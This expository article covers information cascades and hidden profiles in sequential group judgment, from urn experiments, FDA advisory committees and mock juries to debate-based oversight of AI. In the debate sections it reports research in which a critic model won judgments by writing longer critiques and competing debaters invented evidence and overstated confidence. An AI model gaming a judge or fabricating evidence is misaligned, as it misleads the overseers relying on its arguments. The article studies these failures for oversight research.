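# Information cascades and hidden profiles when human or AI judges deliberate in sequence

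## Two ways a group can lose evidence its members hold

Committees, juries and review panels exist partly because no single member knows everything that bears on a decision. But a group can fail to use what its members know, and economists and social psychologists have described two ways this happens. In an information cascade, people who decide one after another follow the earlier decisions instead of using their own evidence. In a hidden profile, individual members hold facts that would settle the question, but the group discusses what everybody already knew and those facts go unshared. Research on both began with human groups and now includes groups of language models. It also bears on proposals for overseeing AI in which one or more judges rule on an argument between two AI systems.

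### One patch, three reviewers

An invented example shows both failures. An AI coding assistant writes a faulty patch for a payments program and says it is safe to release. Ruth, Samir and Tova review this answer, speaking in that order.

Suppose they announce only verdicts. Ruth has watched a few payments go through and says "safe". Samir has noticed that the patch resembles an older one that worked, and he says "safe" too. Both have only weak evidence. Tova saw a payment fail on a test machine that sometimes malfunctions. She cannot tell how weak her colleagues' evidence is. Both presumably checked something before approving the patch, so she concludes that the machine was probably at fault and also says "safe".

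Now suppose they talk freely and give reasons. All three have read a report that the patch passed every test, and they found the assistant's explanation convincing. Each also knows one fact the others don't. Ruth knows that the tests used only dollar amounts. Samir knows that the patch rounds every amount to two decimal places. Tova knows that some customers pay in Kuwaiti dinars, which use three decimal places. No single fact is alarming, but together they mean that the patch will corrupt payments. The three keep discussing the test report, Tova sees no reason to bring up currencies, and they approve the patch.

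### Cascades, herds and the arithmetic of evidence

Tova's failed payment is a private signal, meaning evidence about the right answer that only one member of the group has seen. An information cascade occurs when each person in a sequence rationally follows earlier decisions regardless of their own private signal, so later decisions add no information. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) attribute the problem to what people can observe. If each person saw all the earlier signals, evidence would accumulate until late deciders were almost certain to choose correctly, but if they see only the earlier choices, it can stop accumulating after a handful of people. The urn experiments on cascades make this easy to calculate.

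Odds show what gets lost. Odds of 3 to 1 for a claim mean that it is three times as likely to be true as false. To update on a new fact, multiply the current odds by the fact's likelihood ratio, which is how probable the fact would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Say the patch starts at even odds, Ruth's and Samir's observations each favour it by 3 to 2, and Tova's counts 3 to 1 against it. Pooled, they give:

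1/1 × 3/2 × 3/2 × 1/3 = 3/4

The patch is more likely faulty than safe, but Tova hears only the earlier reviewers' verdicts, not what they observed. Suppose she knows that four checks in five give evidence worth 3 to 1 and the rest only 3 to 2. Two approvals in a row are then worth roughly 5 to 1 in favor of "safe", and her own 3-to-1 evidence of a fault lowers those odds only to about 5 to 3. Since no check is worth more than 3 to 1, she would have said "safe" whatever she had seen. Her verdict is therefore part of a cascade, and a fourth reviewer would learn nothing from it.

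In this arithmetic, opposed signals of equal strength cancel, so when all signals are equally reliable, only the difference between the number for the claim and the number against it matters. The multiplication is valid only for facts that are independent given whether the claim is true. If Ruth and Samir had watched the same payments, we would have to leave out the second 3/2.

Herding is a broader term for any convergence on what others chose, whether or not it is a rational inference from their choices. People also converge because they like to conform or fear for their reputations. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people who can see one another's signals also converge, and on the correct choice. A unanimous panel is therefore poor evidence of a cascade. To demonstrate one, an experimenter has to know each person's private signal and show that people with contrary signals followed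 the others when it was reasonable to do so.

### Hidden profiles

Garold Stasser and William Titus began studying the other failure in the laboratory in 1985. In a hidden-profile task, the facts every member receives (shared information) favour a wrong option, but the facts that go to only one member each (unshared information) reveal the right one once pooled. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example in which three judges choose between two candidates. Candidate A has six good points and three bad ones, and candidate B has three good points and six bad ones. All three judges know A's three bad points and B's three good ones, but each judge knows only two of A's good points and two of B's bad points, with no overlap between judges. Each judge therefore sees two good points and three bad ones for A, and three good points and two bad ones for B, and begins the discussion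 preferring the worse candidate.

Experimenters also run a full-information condition, in which every member receives all the facts at the start, to check that a wrong choice comes from splitting the information and not from a puzzle that is too hard. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) make the same comparison with language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, and they do not tell the agents that their information differs. Not knowing this is a large part of the difficulty. In the discussion, Tova had no idea that dinars mattered, whereas in the cascade Tova knew that a failed payment was relevant and had a reason to discount it.

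The two failures also respond differently to the order of speaking. Judgment is sequential when each member hears earlier verdicts before committing to one, and simultaneous when all commit before hearing any. Simultaneous judgment prevents a cascade, but it doesn't bring out the facts missing in a hidden profile. In the example with two candidates, all three members would still vote for B. Discussion can bring out those facts, but it also exposes members to each other's opinions, which can allow a cascade.

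### Unstated, unused, or wrong together

A group can lose evidence because the members who hold it never state it. This happens in a hidden profile and also in a cascade, where members hear each other's verdicts but not the evidence behind them. The obvious remedy is to get members to say what they know.

A group can also lose evidence that a member has stated, because nobody uses it. More discussion will not help in that case. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found this with AI judges who ruled on a proposed solution after hearing an AI critic. With two of the five pairs of models they tried, the judges checked the solution much less often after hearing the critic, and summarised the critic's objection when they should have tested it.

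Judges can also make the same mistake without influencing each other. If the three reviewers sat in separate rooms and each read the same flawed test report, they would probably all approve. When judges are wrong on the same cases, their errors are correlated, and their votes are worth less than the same number of independent votes. An observer who sees only the three matching verdicts cannot tell correlated errors from copying.

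### When more votes help

The usual argument for having several judges comes from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each voter independently has the same probability, above one half, of being right. As the number of voters (kept odd to avoid ties) grows, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 84% with five, and 92% with eleven. If ten of those eleven voters copy the other one, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

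The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes can fail to be independent even when they do not affect one another. Voters who don't influence one another may still rely on the same witness, learn the same method or sit in the same noisy room, and each of these common causes pushes their errors in the same direction. A more realistic version of the theorem allows for common evidence that misleads everybody. Larger majorities still do better in this version, but their accuracy is capped. If the evidence misleads in one case out of ten and points the right way in the rest, even an enormous panel is right no more than 90% of the time.

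A hidden profile is worse still for voting, because it breaks the assumption that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people judge a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different exonerating one. Each person votes guilty because they know two facts for guilt and only one for innocence, although the group as a whole has three facts for innocence and two for guilt. Adding more jurors in the same position would only increase the majority for the wrong verdict.

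### Judged debate

Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of their output. This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad, which is doubtful once the system knows more than they do. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI point out what the human would miss. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one agent gains, the other loses. Training by self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself, then reinforces whatever behavior wins. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares the agents to expert witnesses arguing before a jury that knows less than either does.

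An example from Irving and colleagues shows how a weak judge could settle a hard question. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous limit. The judge cannot count them, but Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must be false too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and after a modest number of rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. In complexity theory, a judge limited to fast computation can settle any problem in the class PSPACE (roughly, those solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long they take) if both debaters play perfectly. The same judge checking one adviser's answer can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy. With human judges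 and real arguments, the method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they leave to experiment. OpenAI's page also concedes that people may turn out to be poor judges who believe whatever they want to believe.

Judged debate is thus, among other things, a proposed remedy for unstated evidence. A debater that wins by getting the patch rejected has a reason to mention dinars, if it knows about them. But debate does not ensure that the judge will use the point.

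*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives a concrete version of the reward. One model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the same model in a second role criticises it, and a weaker model judges the result eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solution, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer in training than without one, but only after the experimenters capped the length of the critiques. In early runs without a cap, the critic won almost every time by writing more.

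Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one assigned answer and the judge may ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy resembles a person today deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer. Most experiments have used one judge per debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also convened panels, in which several judges rule on the same question, either by independent votes or after deliberating together. A panel can average out one judge's mistakes, but it is also open to every group failure described above.

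### The other thing called debate

Most papers use the name multi-agent debate for a different procedure, although multi-agent discussion is a clearer term. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced it to improve language models' answers, not to supervise the models. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) describe the typical form in *Debate or Vote*. Several agents answer a question independently, then see one another's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, a majority vote usually decides the answer. There is no separate judge, and no agent is rewarded for defeating another.

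Choi and colleagues found that discussion itself contributed little. Five copies of a small Qwen model averaged 77% across seven benchmarks when they voted on their first answers, and at best 74% when they discussed the questions before voting. A single copy scored 72%. The researchers explain this with a mathematical model in which an agent's expected confidence in the correct answer does not change from round to round. But the agents in that model only count one another's answers and never learn new facts from their peers, so the result cannot establish how much discussion helps when members hold different evidence. It is even less relevant to whether a judge benefits from hearing two opposing advocates.

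Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) study both competitive debate and consensus-seeking discussion in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, and find that the two go wrong differently. Debaters competing for a judge's verdict invented evidence and overstated their confidence, while agents seeking consensus dropped disagreements that should have counted. The paper also ranks the procedures formally, with competitive debate last. That ranking deserves some caution because it scores consensus-seeking discussion by its best equilibrium but competitive debate by its worst, in which the arguments carry no information and the judge does no better than alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other experimenters have found settings where competitive debate does inform the judge.

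## Guessing in turn: the urn experiments on information cascades

In 1992 economists published two models of how sensible people who decide one after another can all make the same mistake. Abhijit Banerjee called the result herd behavior in his model. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presented the other model, which experimenters later turned into a game with urns.

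### The model, one guess at a time

An experimenter tosses a coin to choose between two urns. The red urn holds two red balls and one blue ball, and the blue urn holds two blue and one red. Players take turns drawing a ball from the chosen urn. Each looks at the ball privately, puts it back and announces a guess about the urn. Players hear the earlier guesses but don't see the balls other players drew, and a correct guess earns money. Each ball is a private signal that matches the urn's color two times in three, so it favors the urn of that color by odds of 2 to 1.

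The first player has only their own ball as evidence and guesses its color, so everyone else can work out what it was. If the second player draws the other color, the two balls cancel out and the odds are even. We assume that players in this position go with their own ball, which is reasonable because the first player may have made a mistake. *Information choice in a social learning experiment* (Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019) shows that even a tiny chance of such mistakes makes one's own signal the better guide.

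If the first two players both guess red, the third infers that both drew red balls, which puts the odds at 4 to 1 for the red urn. Drawing a blue ball would cut those odds to 2 to 1, which still favors red, so the third player says "red" either way. The fourth player therefore learns nothing from that guess, faces the same 4 to 1 odds, and also says "red", as does everyone after. If the first two players disagree, their guesses cancel out and the third player is in the same position as the first.

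Say the urn really is red. The first two players both draw red with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and both draw blue with probability 1/9. Otherwise they differ, and the next pair starts afresh with the same chances. So whenever a cascade begins, and for any signal that is right with probability p, the chance that it is the wrong one is:

(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²) = (1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5

Adding players to the line doesn't change this figure. With these urns, four lines in five are in a cascade by the time the fifth player guesses, and on average fewer than four players reveal anything about their ball. The chance of a wrong cascade rises to 2 in 7 in the original 1992 version, because players facing even odds choose at random.

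This can happen even when every player guesses sensibly. A player far down the line is right 80% of the time, compared with 67% for someone guessing alone. Most draws still go unused, because players make the guess that is best for themselves and gain nothing by informing the people behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an information externality.

In Banerjee's model, the right answer is instead a point between 0 and 1, and people are rewarded only for choosing it exactly. Some people have no signal. The others have one that is either exactly right or pure noise, and they don't know which. Wrong cascades still occur, even though people can choose any point in that range.

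### Five judges in ten orders

Suppose five judges each draw one ball, and three of the balls point to the right answer and two to the wrong one. If the judges vote at the same time, the right answer wins 3 to 2. If they vote in turn, the result can depend on who goes first.

Two wrong signals can be arranged among five judges in ten ways. In one, the two judges with wrong signals speak first. The third judge has a correct signal but reasonably follows them, as do the fourth and fifth, so all five give the wrong answer. In three others, two judges with correct signals speak first and all five give the right answer. In the remaining six, the first two judges disagree, and the right answer wins by 3 to 2 or 4 to 1.

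Speaking in turn can also help a panel, so this example alone could make the harm seem greater than it is. If three of the five signals are wrong, a simultaneous vote always fails, but a panel that speaks in turn succeeds if the two judges with correct signals speak first. Averaged over all the signals that five judges might draw, speaking in turn makes a wrong majority only slightly more likely than a simultaneous vote does. The difference grows with the size of the panel, as the following chances of a wrong majority show.

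| Judges | All vote at once | Judges speak in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| 5 | 21.0% | 22.6% |
| 9 | 14.5% | 20.5% |
| 25 | 4.2% | 20.0% |

Speaking in turn makes no difference with three judges, because two matching votes already decide the outcome. With 25 judges, it eliminates almost all the benefit of the larger panel. The calculation assumes that the signals are independent.

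The order also matters when some judges are better informed than others. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) show that if the best-informed person decides first, everyone else follows immediately, so the group uses only one person's evidence. If the first person is slightly less reliable than the others, the second person acts on their own signal, and everyone from the third person onward is better off. An expert who speaks late can also break a cascade. They therefore suggest that a group may do best to hear its least reliable members first, but add that this order is unlikely to arise by itself.

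### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with students. Groups of six played repeated rounds of the urn game, guessing in a random order and earning cash for correct guesses. The experimenters knew what each person had drawn, so they could tell a cascade from mere agreement. In the version with two-to-one urns, the early guesses were lopsided enough to make following them rational in 56 rounds, and cascades formed in 41 of those.

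This is good evidence that cascades happen, but weaker evidence that the players reasoned as they do in the model. In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck point out that players would behave the same way if they used a simple rule of thumb, in which they follow their own signal unless one answer leads by at least two, and then choose the leading answer. The rule works well in the urn game, where all signals are equally strong, but it would do worse among people whose evidence differs in quality.

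The game also makes it hard to detect when players follow others too readily. In theory, a player should follow when one answer leads by two, and when it leads by one, a player with a contrary signal does equally well either way. The clearest mistake a player can make is therefore to follow too little.

Georg Weizsäcker found that this mistake was common when he pooled the data from 13 such experiments in 2010. He used the actual results to calculate how often a player in each situation would have won by following the others, which took earlier players' errors into account. When going against their own signal was the better choice, players still followed it more than half the time. The average player gave up their signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds would have justified doing so.

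Such stubbornness costs the player money but helps later players, because a player who sticks with a contrary signal reveals it. This may partly explain why cascades often break in the laboratory, although in the model they last forever. In 2007, Jacob Goeree and colleagues ran experiments with lines of 20 and 40 people and found that many cascades were short-lived.

Later work has qualified Weizsäcker's finding. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) cites a re-analysis with more data and a modified method, which found a smaller bias toward one's own signal, and an experiment in which the bias appeared only when the signal conflicted with what others had chosen.

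Other designs have produced the opposite mistake, too much reliance on earlier guesses. Duffy and colleagues had people in lines of four choose either to draw a ball or to see the earlier guesses, but not both. In theory, the first three players should draw a ball and only the fourth should look at the guesses. Most people in third place chose to see the guesses instead. Earlier players erred so often that even the fourth would have done better to draw a ball. Duffy and colleagues conclude that the apparent bias toward private evidence may come from the standard design, in which most mistakes can go in only one direction.

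Cavatorta and colleagues changed what players could see when deciding in turn whether to invest in a project. Each player knew how many others had invested, but not how many had declined or their own place in line. A player with a good signal should still invest after seeing no investments, since that player may be first. Yet in groups of 10 and 19, players who saw no investments usually declined. The same players followed the crowd too little when many others had invested. Whether people trust themselves or the crowd too much evidently depends on what the procedure lets them see.

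### Strong signals, finer answers and public news

In the urn game a lead of two outweighs any ball, because every ball is evidence of the same strength, 2 to 1. In 2000 Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen studied signals of varying strength. They proved that, with two possible answers, a long enough line is certain to settle on the right one if and only if private signals are unbounded, meaning that they can be arbitrarily strong. With unbounded signals, someone will eventually draw one strong enough to outweigh the earlier guesses, however lopsided, and that person's dissent alerts everyone behind. If signal strength has a limit, the earlier guesses never convey more evidence than about two of the strongest possible signals. The result applies to very long lines, and a panel of five judges can't count on one of them holding decisive evidence.

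Cascades also depend on coarse answers. Suppose the players have to state how likely the red urn is, and earn more the closer they are to the truth. After two red balls, the third player would say 89% after drawing red and 67% after drawing blue. In the original game, the third player would have guessed "red" in either case, but now the fourth player can tell which color the third player drew. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their survey that a cascade can't start as long as every change in belief changes the answer.

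They also show that this protection can easily fail. If the scale stops at 75%, everyone whose belief is higher has to give the same answer. In the urn game, three red balls in a row would then be enough for a cascade, since the fourth player would say 75% after drawing either color. Adding options doesn't always help either, because an attractive middle option can draw people in early and start a cascade sooner.

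Even a long cascade is fragile because it rests on the evidence of a few early players. In the urn game, if the experimenter shows everybody one blue ball during a red cascade, the odds in favor of red fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. The next player to draw blue is back at even odds and says "blue". This happens however many people had joined the cascade.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated how much public news would help a line of 1,000 people whose signals are right 75% of the time. Without public news, the line ends in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public signal over the whole sequence raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. But a weak public signal released before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, because it makes the first choices less informative.

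### Paying for the group's answer

Players in the standard game care only about their own guesses, whereas committee members usually want the committee to be right. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, compared the two situations. When they paid players for their own correct guesses, they saw the cascades that Anderson and Holt had found. When they paid everyone according to whether the majority was right, cascades became much rarer. In a third version, players earned more for matching the majority than for being correct, and many cascades formed.

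The example of the five judges shows why caring about the group's result changes a judge's reasoning. Suppose that two judges with wrong signals have voted and the third, whose signal is correct, cares only about the majority verdict. A third vote for the wrong answer would decide the verdict. A vote for the right answer changes the outcome only if both remaining judges also vote for it. If they vote according to their signals, three signals favor the right answer and two oppose it. So in the only case where the third judge's vote matters, the judge's own signal is the better guide. The fourth and fifth judges can reason the same way, and the panel reaches the right answer by 3 votes to 2.

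Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione proved a general version of this in 2000. In elections between two options where the voters are alike, voting in turn can achieve whatever voting simultaneously can. Some of these sequential votes look like cascades, with late voters ignoring their signals. Dekel and Piccione call that appearance deceptive, because the outcomes match those of a simultaneous vote (quoted in Anderson, Holt and colleagues, 2022, *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts*).

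The proof doesn't guarantee that a real committee will behave this well. Ali, Goeree and colleagues (2008) note that the same elections have other equilibria, in which voters do respond to earlier votes. They also compared simultaneous and sequential voting in the laboratory, using groups that needed a unanimous vote to convict. Groups of six convicted 27% of guilty defendants and 3% of innocent ones when they voted simultaneously, and 38% and 13% when they voted in turn. Ali and colleagues say that some later voters with evidence of innocence seem to have copied earlier votes to convict. The comparison is rough because the two sets of votes came from different universities ten years apart, and the researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

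### When judges give their reasons

The model assumes that nobody hears the evidence behind a guess, which would no longer be true if players in the urn game honestly announced which ball they had drawn. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch therefore expect people to converge on the right answer when communication is "credible and costless".

A short panel also needs a chance to vote again. If the five judges, in their unlucky order, each announce a signal along with a vote, the third judge knows of two signals for the wrong answer and one for the right one, and still votes wrong. The fourth sees a tie and votes right, as does the fifth. The wrong answer wins by 3 votes to 2, even though all the evidence is now public. If the judges vote only after everyone has announced their signals, they get it right.

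Seeing other people's guesses can help even when all the evidence is public. Agranov and colleagues put people in groups of eight to guess an urn's color over 20 rounds, with signals that were right only 60% of the time. Some groups saw every member's signals, and others saw the signals and everyone's past guesses. The guesses contained no new evidence, but the people who saw them chose the better-supported color more often. They relied on the guesses mainly when the numbers of red and green signals were close, probably because others had already counted the signals.

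A ball's color needs no interpretation and the players know exactly how reliable it is, whereas a judge's reason may be mistaken or taken from an earlier speaker. Suppose the first judge says that a patch passed every test, and the next two give the same reason after hearing it. If the fourth judge counts these as three separate reasons, the panel is no better off than if it had heard only verdicts. People are poor at correcting for such repetition. Agranov and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Erik Eyster, Matthew Rabin and Weizsäcker in which four people moved at a time, so players had to allow for the influence of earlier groups on later ones. They rarely did, and on average they would have done better to ignore their predecessors.

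Someone could check the first judge's reason, but each judge may prefer to leave that to others. Suppose that after two matching guesses in the urn game, a player can pay to learn which urn is in use. A player whose own ball agrees with the guesses is 89% likely to be right without checking, so the check would add 11 percentage points. For a player with a contrary ball, it would add 33. If the check costs 40% of the prize, neither player will buy it, even though publishing a single result would give every later player the right answer.

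Cheredina and Lukyanov (2026), in *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades*, analyze a more general version in which a successful check proves one of the two answers but a failed check is inconclusive. Everyone sees each check and its result, and the first person to find proof may earn a reward. The reward can lead people to check even when the result would not change their own choice. But if every check has the same positive cost, people make only a finite number of checks and may stop before anyone finds proof. A failed check can also start a lasting cascade on the wrong answer.

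## Expert committees and mock juries that vote one after another

The urn experiments tested students in a game with simple evidence and small prizes. Committee experts know their subject and talk before they vote, and jurors hear a whole trial, so both groups might be harder to sway. The largest body of evidence comes from the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which new drugs and medical devices companies may sell.

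### The FDA changes its voting rule

The FDA consults these committees of outside experts on its hardest applications. A committee usually meets for a day, hears from the company and the agency, discusses the evidence and votes on questions such as whether a drug is safe. The FDA doesn't have to follow the result, but according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 such meetings, it follows 97% of unanimous recommendations and 82% of majority ones.

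Until 2007, FDA committee members voted in turn, each announcing and explaining a vote before the next member spoke. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, quote the member who had to vote first on the painkiller Vioxx in 1999: "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." In August 2007 the FDA told its committees to vote simultaneously so that early voters wouldn't influence later ones, citing Banerjee's model of herd behavior. Members now vote by pressing buttons, and they reveal and explain their votes only after the count.

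The votes stayed public. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees*, connect this openness with the suspicion that experts collude with drug companies. Because the votes are public, a member who worries about looking foolish still has some reason to vote with the expected majority, although that majority is now harder to predict.

### Telling herding from shared evidence

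Newham and Midjord collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions from meetings between 1996 and 2014. Committees were unanimous on 48% of the questions when they voted in turn and on 29% when they voted simultaneously. That difference doesn't prove herding, because the drugs reviewed later, under simultaneous voting, may have been harder to judge. Members also see the same presentations, so they would often agree even without hearing one another's votes.

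To separate the two explanations, Newham and Midjord fitted a statistical model of how members vote. In the model, all members start with the same estimate of how likely "yes" is to be the right answer, based on features of the question. Each member also has a private signal, and votes yes if the evidence meets that member's own standard of proof. Some members take the earlier votes into account and others ignore them.

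The simultaneous votes show how often members agree when they have nobody to follow. The order of the sequential votes then helps show how many members follow. Suppose seven members vote yes and three vote no. The no votes could fall anywhere in the voting order if members only share evidence, but votes of the same kind tend to cluster if members follow one another. Clusters could also form if like-minded members sat together, but Newham and Midjord found no relation between voting order and members' education or whether they were regular members.

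They estimate that about half of the members were followers, willing to let earlier votes change their own. Only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, which the member would have cast the other way without hearing the others. The share was this low because a member's own evidence usually agreed with the earlier votes or was strong enough to outweigh them. Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to be followers (55% versus 38%).

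The committees cast about 13 votes per question, so 9% amounts to roughly one herd vote per question, and one vote can turn a lone dissent into unanimity. When Newham and Midjord simulated questions on which yes and no were equally likely to be right, voting in turn raised the share of unanimous results from 9% to 25%. An official who reads a unanimous vote as 13 independent opinions would be overconfident. Still, these committees lose less evidence than a line of players in the urn model. About half of the members keep voting on their own evidence however lopsided the earlier votes are, so later votes still carry information.

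*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a smaller study, found evidence against herding. It examined split votes from 1997 to 2005 on one FDA panel, which reviewed heart and circulatory devices. Members who voted late were more likely to be in the minority, whereas herding should have drawn them into the majority. However, the study excluded unanimous votes, the cases where herding would have been complete. It also found that members who spoke late in the discussion were more often in the minority, even at meetings with simultaneous votes. Simultaneous voting evidently doesn't remove every effect of speaking order.

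### How the voting rule affects discussion

Newham and Midjord use the simultaneous votes as a baseline for the sequential ones. This comparison is fair only if the discussion before the vote stayed much the same, and it seems to have changed. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares transcripts from 1999 to 2016. It uses software that represents words as points in space, with words of similar meaning close together, to measure how widely the words from each meeting were spread. The spread increased after the FDA changed the voting rule. Members also directed a larger share of the questions to one another (9.9%, up from 8.0%) and divided the speaking time more equally.

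The researchers' explanation is that members who expect to hear other people's votes and reasons can wait for them, while members who have to vote without that help need to ask their questions first. If this is right, voting in turn allows herding and also makes unshared information less likely to come out.

After adjusting for differences between the meetings, *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* puts the probability of a unanimous vote at 45% under the old rule and 32% under the new one. Wider discussions account for slightly more than half of that fall, and the rest is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that discussion mattered more than herding, but their results don't settle the question. The unexplained part of the fall is almost as large as the explained part and is estimated imprecisely, so it could include the herding that Newham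 and Midjord found. A wide vocabulary is also only a rough sign that members have shared new facts, since a committee can discuss many subjects that everyone already knows about.

### Whether the recommendations improved

Nobody can check a drug committee's vote against a known answer, as the experimenter can in the urn game. Newham and Midjord instead used their model to calculate how often each voting rule would lead to the correct assessment, and their results depend on how accurate that model is. They found that simultaneous voting would be correct more often than sequential voting, especially when members had weak evidence or when followers forgot that earlier voters might have been following too.

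The researchers who studied the transcripts looked instead at what happened to drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. They counted withdrawals for safety or effectiveness reasons, as well as new or stronger boxed warnings, the most serious safety warnings the FDA puts on a label.

| Outcome after approval | Committee voted in turn | Committee voted simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
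| Withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| First boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Stronger boxed warning | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they had not simply become stricter. But the later drugs had been on the market for less time, which gave problems less chance to emerge. When the researchers adjusted for this, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant. Every committee switched at the same time, so no group kept the old rule for comparison, and the FDA was also tightening its limits on conflicts of interest. The data capture almost none of the good drugs that committees wrongly rejected, because those drugs rarely reach patients.

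Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, also combined meeting transcripts with a statistical model, and they estimate that deliberation makes FDA committees significantly more accurate. The findings above are therefore not a reason for less discussion. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* advises groups to "share information, but suppress sharing of judgments" until everyone has voted.

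### Early majorities and straw polls in mock juries

In mock jury studies, researchers show volunteers a trial and control who sits on each jury and which voting procedure it uses, which they can't do with the FDA data. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001) review these studies alongside studies of real juries in *Jury Decision Making*, and find that the verdict most jurors favor at the start becomes the jury's verdict about 90% of the time.

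This could be herding, but jurors who have heard the same trial may also agree because the evidence is clear. Simple copying can't explain why mock juries convicted 45% of the time when four of six jurors initially favored conviction, but acquitted 79% of the time when four of six initially favored acquittal. If jurors just joined the larger side, the two rates would be equal. The difference is more consistent with jurors taking reasonable doubt seriously, because one good argument for innocence can be enough to acquit.

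Real juries may be less lenient than mock juries. Evenly split mock juries of six convicted only 15% of the time, but two studies of real juries that were evenly split on the first ballot found conviction rates of 50% and 71%. Those studies included only 10 and 24 such juries, respectively.

James Davis and colleagues ran experiments on straw polls, which are votes jurors take during deliberation to see where everyone stands. Devine and colleagues conclude from these experiments, including one published in 1988, and from related work that the sequence of earlier votes influences whether jurors change their minds. It also matters whether the poll is early or late, and public or secret.

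Public polls don't always produce agreement, though. In a 1985 experiment by Norbert Kerr and Robert MacCoun, public polling in close cases made small juries less likely to deadlock and larger ones more likely. The evidence on frequent polls is also mixed. Kerr found in 1982 that juries polled at regular intervals deadlocked somewhat less often, but Davis and colleagues found in 1993 that they deadlocked more often. Perhaps a public vote can commit jurors to a position as well as show them which side is winning. Deadlock is also a poor measure of accuracy, since a correct minority may have held out.

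A 1995 experiment by Kameda and Sugimori shows that a jury's decision can depend heavily on whom jurors hear first. Each six-person jury considered a capital case and began with four members on one side and two on the other. Some juries deliberated as a whole and usually chose the death penalty. The others first met in two groups of three, with both dissenters in the same group, where they were the majority. When these juries reunited, they never chose the death penalty and usually deadlocked.

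### Answering alone, then talking in separate groups

Small groups can also make a crowd more accurate. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, ran an experiment with 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. Participants had 20 seconds to answer each of eight numerical questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five to discuss four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again, alone.

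The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Having a second try doesn't explain this, because on questions the groups had not discussed, people's second answers reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%. The groups also did better than seven simple formulas for combining their members' first answers, including the median and an average weighted by confidence. When Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 students, the students said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together.

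Discussion had two effects on the errors. It reduced the bias, the part of the error that the groups had in common, and it pulled members of the same group closer together while pushing different groups further apart. The second effect sounds harmful, but averaging takes care of it. If separate groups make independent errors around a common bias b, and their answers have variance v, the average of m groups has an expected squared error of:

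b² + v/m

In an invented example, b² and v, the variance of the groups' average first answers, are both 100 before discussion. Discussion lowers b² to 36 and raises v to 164. With one group, the error is 200 with or without discussion. With four groups, it is 125 without discussion and 77 with it. Without discussion, the error can't fall below 100 however many people are added, because adding people doesn't reduce the bias they share.

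The experiment's results follow the same pattern. One or two group answers were no better than the first answers of the same five or ten people, and the advantage appeared only with three or more groups. Taking people's revised answers from different groups also helped. Five such answers, each from a separate group, were on average more accurate than all 5,180 first answers combined.

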